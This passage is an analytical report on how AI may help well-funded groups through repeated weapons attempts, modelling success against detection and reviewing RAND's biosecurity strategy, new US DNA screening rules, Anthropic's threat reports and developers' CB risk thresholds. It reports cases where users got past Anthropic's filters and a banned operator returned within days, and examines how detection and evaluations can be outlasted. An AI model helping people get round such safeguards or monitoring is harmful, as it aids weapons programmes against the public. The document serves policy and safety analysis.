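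Cheap computing and cheap real tests therefore make each other more useful, and AI probably saves the most where a group has both. A group that builds drones can compare its simulation with a real flight the same afternoon, while a nuclear programme may have to rely for years on calculations it cannot check. The Yemeni cell falls between the two. Its offline toolkit is only as reliable as the flight data the members have checked it against, and one failed launch provides little data. But they can correct the toolkit after every later launch despite Anthropic's ban.

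## Procurement, delay and the risk of being caught

The Yemeni cell can correct its simulation after every launch, but each launch requires another rocket. Someone has to get the parts, wait for them to arrive and fire the rocket in the open. AI does little of this work, and money makes it easier but doesn't remove the delay or the risk of being caught.

A *round* is one complete iteration, from purchase to diagnosis. In an invented example, a round lasts six months, with one month for design and diagnosis, three for deliveries, and two for building and testing. If AI halved the time for design and diagnosis, a round would take five and a half months, and the group would complete about 11 rounds in five years rather than ten. Halving the delivery time instead would allow 13. A rich group can order supplies for several rounds in advance, but a failure often changes which supplies are needed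 next, so some of that stock would go to waste.

Each purchase also risks alerting the authorities. If that risk is 0.5% per purchase and a round takes ten purchases, the risk is about 5% per round and about 39% over ten rounds. Tests add to this risk, and the realistic tests that teach a group most about a weapon also tend to be the easiest for outsiders to notice.

### The chance of succeeding before detection

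Suppose each round succeeds with probability *p* and gives the group away with probability *d*, independently of each other. Detection ends the programme, except that a round which succeeds and gives the group away still counts as a success. If neither happens, the group is back where it started. Its chance S of succeeding before detection therefore satisfies S = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)S, which gives

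S = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

The earlier figure of 46% for an attacker on a defended network comes from the same calculation. If *p* and *d* are both 5%, the chance of succeeding before being caught is 51%. If AI doubles *p* to 10%, that chance rises to 69%, though better detection would lower it again.

| Detection risk per round | Success rate 5% | Success rate 10% | Success rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
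| 2% | 72% | 85% | 93% |
| 5% | 51% | 69% | 83% |
| 10% | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| 20% | 21% | 36% | 56% |

The odds of success are *p* / (*d*(1 − *p*)), so doubling *d* halves them. If *p* doubles from 5% to 10%, the authorities would have to raise *d* from 5% to about 10.6% to cancel the gain.

The risk of detection also limits how much extra funding improves a group's chance of success. With *p* and *d* at 5%, a group that can pay for 20 rounds has a 45% chance of success, and one that can pay for 40 has a 50% chance. Unlimited funds would raise that only to 51%. Without any risk of detection, the chance would be 64% with 20 rounds and 87% with 40.

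The formula is too simple in two ways. First, groups differ in how well they keep secrets, which raises their average chance of success. If half of them face a 1% risk of detection per round and the other half 9%, the average risk is still 5%, but the average chance of success is about 60% instead of 51%. Second, detection does not always end a programme. Japanese police, for example, left their samples from one of Aum Shinrikyo's releases untested. So *d* has to be the chance that somebody notices, understands and acts. Even then, a state can often continue, as North Korea has, so the formula fits covert private groups much better.

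### Fewer traces or more?

AI can lower the risk of being caught by reducing the number of rounds. It can also shorten each round, but this reduces only the risks that grow with time, such as the risk that staff talk. If the risk is 5% per round and half of it comes from time, halving the length of a round lowers *d* to about 3.75% and raises the chance of success from 51% to 58%. If all of the risk comes from purchases and tests, faster rounds don't reduce it.

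Cheaper rounds, by contrast, may increase the overall risk of being caught, because a group that can afford more rounds will probably run more. The table's baseline is a group with money for ten rounds, a 5% success rate and a 5% detection risk.

| What AI changes | Succeeds | Caught first | Runs out of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Halves the price, so the group can afford 20 rounds | 45% | 42% | 13% |
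| Doubles the success rate | 55% | 25% | 21% |
| Doubles the success rate and the detection risk | 46% | 42% | 12% |

Halving the price raises the chances of success and capture by almost the same amount. A study that measured only the savings would not show this.

The last row matters because using AI can itself give a group away. A commercial AI model won't talk to the police, as a human consultant might, but its provider may keep a record of what the group asked. Anthropic argues that providers now see signs of threats that governments don't, and that researchers sometimes inadvertently disclose secrets to a model. Under the formula, a provider's monitoring would have to expose about 6% of rounds on its own to cancel out a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%.

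That figure is for a group with unlimited money. If AI doubled both the success rate and the detection risk, such a group's chance of eventually succeeding would rise only from 51% to 53%. For a group with money for ten rounds, it would rise from 33% to 46%, because the chance of running out of money first would fall from 36% to 12%. So the records AI providers hold should deter a rich, patient group more than one that is short of money. This assumes that the group knows about the risk and that somebody reviews the records.

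### RAND's case for detection and deterrence

RAND (2026) published a strategy on 18 August for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, focusing on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. The strategy layers nine measures because, lead author Steph Guerra explains, no single one is certain to work. Her team examined what different kinds of actor can do at each step before an attack, and where each measure would slow them down.

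Limits on materials or information might stop individuals with few resources, but states and other well-resourced groups "might be immune to access controls", according to RAND's main findings as reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. RAND still supports those controls. For groups that get past them, it also recommends a system that detects misuse early and deterrence that makes an attack look damaging to the attacker and unlikely to benefit them.

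Access controls mostly make attempts more expensive or less likely to work, and a rich group can pay for more attempts. Money helps less against detection, because every extra attempt is another chance to be caught. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, relays the report's conclusion that biology currently favours the attacker. Being able to retry gives an attacker an advantage only if the defenders learn nothing from the failures.

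RAND also argues that signals too weak to mean anything alone can form a pattern. Suppose one customer in 100,000 works for a covert weapons programme, and such customers are 20 times as likely as others to make a certain kind of odd request. After one odd request, the chance that the customer works for such a programme is still only about 1 in 5,000. Three independent requests from the same customer, each seen by a different company, raise it to 7%, and four raise it to about 62%. A company that sees only its own request has no grounds to act. RAND therefore wants a central system for sharing information, which no single organisation can provide.

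Real signals are rarely independent, though. A legitimate laboratory working on a dangerous disease will make several odd requests for the same innocent reason, so the true chance after four signals would be lower than 62%. Pooling would also create a large file on scientists who have done nothing wrong. Investigators would need a way to clear these scientists quickly, or false alarms would take up the time they need for real cases.

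Deterrence affects whether a group starts at all. Suppose its leaders will go ahead only if they see at least a 60% chance of success. They would not start with *p* and *d* both at 5%, but they would if AI doubled *p*. Raising *d* to about 7.5% would then be enough to deter them, a much smaller increase than the one needed to cancel AI's whole effect. However, their decision depends on their own estimate of *d*. Aum's leaders had got away with earlier crimes and presumably thought it was low.

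Governments can also make a successful attack less worthwhile to the attacker. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attack that causes little damage is less attractive to attempt. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, from a project led by Elizabeth Sherwood Randall, builds its framework on a similar idea. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* takes a view close to RAND's on states. It focuses on their incentives because it is hard to stop states by controlling materials or knowledge when they have so much money and so much biological research also has peaceful uses.

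Threatening to punish an attacker requires knowing who it was. In an item carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says the United States is still not fully ready to identify the attacker after a biological attack. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists better attribution among its priorities, along with enforcing the existing protections on materials and equipment. Preparedness has the advantage of working whoever the attacker is.

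Guerra told Axios that AI's biological capabilities are advancing very fast but that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". RAND argues for acting now because the measures need research, legal work and international agreement, all of which take years. The argument is sensible, but the public summaries give no estimate of how much any of the nine measures would raise the chance of catching a funded group.

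### New American rules on synthetic DNA

Governments can monitor orders for synthetic DNA, and the United States tightened its rules on them in November 2026. The previous rules, from April 2024, already restricted which suppliers federally funded scientists could use, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 rules.

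The White House issued the replacement on 5 November. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

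Against a funded group, reports and records probably matter more than refusals. A refused order delays the group and blocks one purchase, while a reported order also raises *d*. Records make the risk of detection grow with every round, which the formula leaves out, because an investigator who becomes suspicious in the fifth year can look back at the first four. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points each round, a group with a 5% success rate per round has only a 34% chance of succeeding before detection. Doubling the success rate raises this to 55%, a larger gain in both percentage points and odds than the rise from 51% to 69% with constant risk. Long records therefore make persistence more dangerous for the group and make AI that saves rounds more valuable to it.

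Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also approves, and expects a huge amount of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness. NTI adds that a later administration could revise the policy, and asks Congress to require screening by law across the whole market.

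Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. An open letter of 3 June, published in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also asked for mandatory screening, and for records so that investigators can trace orders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed it, The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to a rare combination of support from both parties and from industry.

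Industry has mixed motives on screening. Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, heads a company that sells synthetic DNA. Screening costs his company money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. He would therefore benefit if his competitors had to screen too, though that does not make him wrong. Honest customers bear some of the delay, which is why Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, include cheap and easy access for legitimate users among their goals for 2030. To deter misuse, they also want enough uncertainty about screening that somebody with bad intentions cannot plan around it.

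### A buyer and five research projects

Anthropic's September threat report, which described the Yemeni cell, also contains evidence that trained and funded people want AI's help. In one case, a user who identified himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude research and draft paperwork for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably Russian government bodies and defence companies.

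Most of this was office work. Claude drafted tender specifications and requests for quotes in three languages, while automated tools collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets. Anthropic says this completely automated work that would have taken a procurement clerk a lot of time. The automation lowers *r*, the running costs in the cost formula, and shortens the time the buyer spends on forms in each round. It would not make a supplier deliver sooner, and Anthropic does not say how much of what he ordered arrived.

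The same case shows how using AI can increase the risk of being caught. The user had Claude write briefings to his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and Anthropic could read them. But most of his requests looked mundane individually, as Anthropic points out, so someone had to look at them together to see the pattern. RAND's argument about weak signals therefore also applies within a single account.

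The other evidence is five biology cases, all involving working scientists:

- In one, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus, for work at a military research institute. The research later continued, with Claude helping to edit its write-ups.
- In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a different virus. The filters confined this user to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judges that the help was limited and mostly clerical.
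- A third user, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory, had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.
- The last two cases concerned computer design of molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. State research programmes supported both.

Anthropic did not allege that any of these researchers intended harm, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* (10 September). The same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic adds that some scientists may not know what their research is for, as was true of thousands of people in the Soviet biological programme.

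Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Multiplying by 12 would overstate the annual total, because a project that lasts a year would be counted every month.

The cases do show demand from scientists who had institutions behind them. Several went to some trouble to use a model that was not available where they worked. They would have had little reason to do so if money and colleagues already gave them everything a model offers, as the money argument supposes. But the benefit may have been modest. Saving a week on a grant application, for example, is useful but does not make someone better at laboratory work. All the help Anthropic describes was with reading, planning, analysis, computer-based design and writing,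 and none of it shows that experiments failed less often.

A developer's own report has other limits. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable ones it had found, so they cannot show what is typical. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, for understandable reasons, so outsiders can't check its interpretation of the cases. Its admission that users got past its controls is more credible because it is embarrassing. But the conclusion Anthropic draws from the cases, that only verified users should have access to the strongest biological capabilities, supports a policy it already favours for its own products. Anthropic does not claim too much, and says explicitly that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude.

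Most importantly, *d* can't be estimated from the report, because Anthropic knows how many projects it found but not how many it missed. The formula also assumes that detection ends a project, which a ban may not do. In the first biology case, the operator of the service that the researchers used was back within days. If only half of such detections end a project, a 10% chance of detection per round means only about a 5% chance per round that the project ends.

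Companies could roughly estimate how many projects each one misses by comparing their findings. Suppose Anthropic had found 35 projects, another developer had independently found 20, and ten were on both lists. Anthropic would have found half of the other developer's projects, which suggests that its 35 were about half of a total of roughly 70. The true total would be higher if projects that are easy for one company to spot are also easy for the other. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the first biology case with the other AI developers affected, but no joint estimate appears to be public.

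## How threat models treat repeated attempts

Companies that cannot count the projects they fail to detect must make assumptions about how those projects work. These assumptions are part of a *threat model*, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Developers use threat models to decide what to test and which safeguards to build. Published threat models mostly describe an attacker who tries once, and none of those below includes an estimate of how many times a group could fail before it had to stop.

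### Months of work and dozens of questions

In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon would take months. It thinks non-experts would need help throughout and would probably send a model dozens of queries over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about ways of defeating its safeguards that keep working across many questions without making the model less capable, and less about brief failures.

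Anthropic thinks that somebody with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from continuing help than from a single session, but it admits that this could be wrong. A non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and the company says it cannot "have a confident view on this". Its filters also aim to block short requests, so they would reduce the risk either way, but Anthropic would be less sure by how much if one session were enough.

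The assumption is reasonable for novices, who cannot ask about a failure before it happens and have nobody else to ask when it does.

The assumption fits a funded team less well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained team makes ten attempts over several years and asks three questions after each of its nine failures. The total of 27 questions is still in the dozens, but the team does most of the work without help. If the model became unavailable, a novice might have to stop, while the team would probably just take longer. How much the team gains depends on how many attempts each answer saves, which is hard to infer from the number of questions. Some trained users do want constant help, such as the researcher in Anthropic's September report who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic makes the assumption only about non-experts and known weapons, and applying it to everyone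 would be a mistake.

Anthropic's tests also don't match the assumption. In its main planning trial for known weapons, participants had two days to write a plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to tell from such results how much a model would help with a project that lasts months, because it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and the tests have to use safer tasks in place of dangerous ones.

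### From helping a team to replacing a specialist

CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, has changed in ways that matter for repeated attempts. In February, a model reached it if it could significantly help "moderately resourced" actors, such as expert-backed teams, develop weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic compared AI to a team of world-class experts helping with hypotheses, design and iteration, so it was considering repeated attempts. But it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

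By June, Anthropic was using version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets these thresholds. A model now reached CB-2 if it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. In September, Anthropic summarised the threshold as the ability to replace rare expert talent, which it called the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

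The new wording is stricter about capability, since replacing a specialist is harder for a model than helping significantly, but looser about harm, which now has to be catastrophic rather than "far beyond" COVID-19. Mythos 5 would probably have been a closer case under the February wording, since Anthropic thought it could materially increase expert teams' chances of success. It might still have fallen short because that wording required more extreme damage.

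There is a good argument for the change. "Significantly help" is vague, since a faster computer also helps, while experts can at least give an opinion on whether a model does the work of a specialist they know. However, the test can miss a model that only reduces the number of failed attempts. The following example uses invented numbers for a team that can pay for 20 attempts.

| | Success rate per attempt | Expected attempts | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
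|---|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 2% | 50 | 33% |
| Team with a model | 5% | 20 | 64% |
| Team with a specialist | 20% | 5 | 99% |

The model does not replace the specialist, so it would fall below the threshold. Yet it almost doubles the team's chance of success and saves 30 of the 45 attempts that the specialist would have saved. The June definition rests on the assumption that the team needs the specialist. A rich team may be able to succeed without one if it can pay for enough failed attempts, in which case a specialist would mostly save it time.

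Anthropic's judgement takes some account of this. It placed Mythos 5 below the threshold partly because the model recovers poorly from critical errors, so a model that recovered better would come closer to CB-2. Anthropic also restricted frontier biology research in Fable 5, the public version, even though it thought the threshold had not been crossed. A model that the test misses may therefore still have safeguards, but only if the company chooses to add them. Those safeguards are also weaker against the richest actors. Anthropic thought that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model.

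A test designed around a single attempt can mislead when a group can try repeatedly, and one of Anthropic's older rules is an example. In a trial that Anthropic reported in February, people with doctorate-level expertise used a model to write a virology protocol. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Under Anthropic's rule, an average of 1.8 or more ruled out the level of capability it was concerned about. This is cautious for a group with one try, because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the attempt. But if a team corrects one flaw after each failed attempt, as in the earlier example, a plan with 5.6 flaws takes 6.6 attempts on average, and one with 1.8 flaws takes 2.8. A model could therefore pass as safe under this rule even if a persistent team using it would succeed on about its third attempt.

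### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Based on the public evidence, the outside review of the September decision agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but it objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

Some of the expert panels may have had fewer than ten members, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one in three qualified experts would find a model's help alarming, a panel of three would include none of them 30% of the time, compared with 2% for a panel of ten. Experts do disagree, and Anthropic reported in February that some found certain outputs concerning while others did not. Small panels are an even bigger problem for measuring failed attempts, since detecting a moderate change in the success rate takes hundreds of attempts.

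The reviewers also think Anthropic may have given the model too few computing resources in the RNA design test. The model could process a million tokens (small units of text), which cost about $50, and could use a graphics processor. The reviewers value the human participants' two to three hours at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Wages and tokens alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15, but including the cost of the processor lowers it.

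A funded group would spend more than $50. One of Mythos 5's eight runs on this task beat the best human score, and at that rate ten runs would have a 74% chance of producing at least one such result, though the group might need physical tests to tell which run it was. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states the general principle that risk assessments have to be conservative, because other people may put far more effort into getting results out of a model than its developer puts into assessing the risk.

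The last objection is that nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the decision before release. Anthropic gave outside organisations a near-final version of the model for some other risks, but it has disclosed nothing similar for chemical and biological weapons. Outside experts take part in its exercises, but Anthropic sets the questions and draws the conclusions. The reviewers want an independent assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision. I think this would be a way to learn about failed attempts. The published summaries mostly give scores, whereas someone with the full transcripts could check whether the model helped teams find their own mistakes.

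### Who counts under OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that a new model had Critical capabilities in cyber operations.

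A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the High level doesn't specify whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Similarly, the Critical level doesn't specify how many attempts an expert may need. A model that leads to one success in two attempts and one that leads to one in 200 could both count as enabling an expert, but only a very rich group could use the second. The critique also warns that AI could greatly boost human attackers in cyber operations before it automates the work. A threshold based on automation would miss this, just as CB-2 can miss a model that helps specialists without replacing them.

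Google instead measures expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by its damage. A model reaches Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI. In the example above, the model that raised a team's chance from 33% to 64% would add a lot of expected harm, even though it replaced nobody. Google's measure therefore accounts for repeated attempts better than the other two.

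But Google leaves out well-resourced actors, who can make the most attempts, and does not define the upper limit of "medium" resources. It explains that the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model. Google is assuming that people with fewer resources gain most, which the evidence on expert teams gives reason to doubt. Its cyber threshold has no such limit on the attacker's resources.

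| Threshold | Who gets the help | Weapon | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known | Significantly help |
| Anthropic, CB-2 in February | Moderately resourced teams | Novel | Significantly help |
| Anthropic, CB-2 in June | Well-resourced teams | Novel | Replace scarce specialists |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Known | Give meaningful help |
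| OpenAI, Critical (first route) | Experts | Novel | Enable development |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Either | Add expected harm on a severe scale |

The other developers' thresholds therefore don't close the gap between CB-1 and CB-2 for funded groups that keep trying to make a known weapon. Google's threshold comes closest to covering these groups, if their resources count as medium.

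None of these thresholds gives a probability of success, a sum of money or a deadline, which is a common weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and Google's latest version, and they cover only written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

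Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that without a record of each change and the reasons for it, outsiders cannot tell a sensible revision from a lower standard. CB-2 shows why such a record is needed, since its two changes have opposite effects.

### Models of lone and low-skilled attackers

In its February report, Anthropic cites Righetti's risk model as preliminary evidence that AI could make attacks with known weapons more likely. Righetti divides potential lone attackers into three types: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. For each type he estimates how many people there are, what share could do the laboratory work, how many the authorities would stop, and how many would try each year. He then estimates the chance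 that an attack starts an epidemic and how many people would die.

Righetti concludes that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and attack planning could raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody took countermeasures. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The uncertainty is much larger than the estimated effect of AI, which is about a factor of seven. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so each range spans a factor of at least 70.

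For a funded group, the model would have to use the chance of succeeding before detection instead of a fixed share of people who could do the work. With the earlier 5% risk of detection per round, doubling the success rate per round from 5% to 10% raises that chance from 51% to 69%, or by about a third. A model with only one try would show the chance doubling from 5% to 10%. It would therefore greatly understate a funded group's chance of success and overstate the proportional effect of AI, but understate the effect in percentage points (5 instead of 18).

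A newer and much larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model with 527 low-skilled participants. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Each participant wrote an attack plan for a fictional attacker with a budget of $7,500 in three scenarios and $75,000 in the nuclear one. One group used the model from the start, another had only public tools, and a third planned without the model for a day and revised its plans with it on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

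The model gave expert-level instructions for all four kinds of weapon, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for only one. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers retested the model and it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

They excluded skilled people for two reasons. The first is that skilled people can already plan attacks, so including them would make AI's effect look larger than it is. This reason is weak, because in a randomised trial the comparison group would contain equally skilled people, and their existing ability would cancel out. If anything, experts might score so highly without the model that its help would be hard to see. The second reason is that most safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model enables people who were not a threat before. Excluding skilled people on that basis is a legitimate choice about which question to answer.

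The revision exercise differs from repeated trial and error because no attempt had failed between drafts, so participants had only the model's comments to respond to. The study also had no group that revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could partly come from four more hours of work. Still, for at least one kind of weapon, the model's effects on writing a plan and on revising one went in opposite directions. A test of first drafts may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model helps after a failure.

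The study counts a gain as material uplift only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, so its definition can exclude gains that save many attempts. On a probability scale, an increase from 5% to 10% is too small to count, although it would cut the expected number of attempts per success from 20 to 10. An increase from 80% to 90% is large enough, although it would save only about one attempt for every seven successes.

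Gupta and colleagues also compare the plans with past plots. In a database they use, 23 of 89 biological plots, or 26%, led to the use of an agent, while technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average chance of 7%. But a real plot may have included several attempts. If a group could repeat a plan with an independent 7% chance each time, its chance of succeeding at least once would pass 26% on the fifth try. Repetition would help less if the 7% average combined a few workable plans with many hopeless ones.

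The graders judged each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded. This makes stages easier to compare, but it leaves out faults that begin in one stage and appear only in a later one, which are the hardest for a team to diagnose. The experts also rated each plan as a whole, but nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the ratings are predictions.

### Six contested assumptions

The last column of the table gives the likely error for a well-funded group. These are judgements based on the arithmetic and evidence so far, and nobody has measured the errors directly.

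| Assumption | Who makes it | Defence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single pass | Gupta and colleagues; Anthropic's rule on critical failures | Many attackers get only one try | Puts the chance of success too low and AI's proportional effect too high |
| A constant success rate | Righetti, in effect, with one figure for each type of person | It is simple, and data are scarce | Too optimistic about unsound approaches, too pessimistic about teams that learn |
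| A novice user | Gupta and colleagues; OpenAI's High level; Anthropic's CB-1 | There are many novices, and AI might newly enable them | Probably misses gains for trained teams that lack one speciality |
| One session | Gupta and colleagues; Anthropic's two-day planning trial | Longer trials are expensive | Misses help after failures, and may overrate a quick first plan |
| No budget or deadline | All three developers' thresholds | One threshold has to cover many groups | Hides large gains for groups short of money and small ones for the richest |
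| No detection | All three developers' thresholds | Developers can test models but not policing | Overstates the chances of covert groups that need many attempts |

Righetti and the Amazon study do allow for the authorities stopping an attacker, but neither lets that risk grow with each further attempt.

Researchers could replace each assumption with a measurement, using harmless work of similar difficulty:

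- **Single pass:** the number of attempts before the first success, and the number of serious flaws left in each plan.
- **Constant success rate:** the success rate after one, two and three failures, and the share of teams that never succeed.
- **Novice user:** the same comparison with trained people, including teams that lack one relevant speciality.
- **One session:** results for teams that have the model for a day, for a week or for the whole project.
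- **No budget or deadline:** the share of teams that have succeeded at each level of spending and after each month.
- **No detection:** the number of purchases and tests per attempt, with and without AI, and how often investigators notice them in exercises.

Some of this needs little more than better records. Anthropic has already counted critical failures in plans, and Active Site has counted attempts. Varying how long teams can use the model would require a new trial, but that trial would directly test the assumption that people need sustained help. Anthropic relies on this assumption to decide which safeguard failures to fix first.
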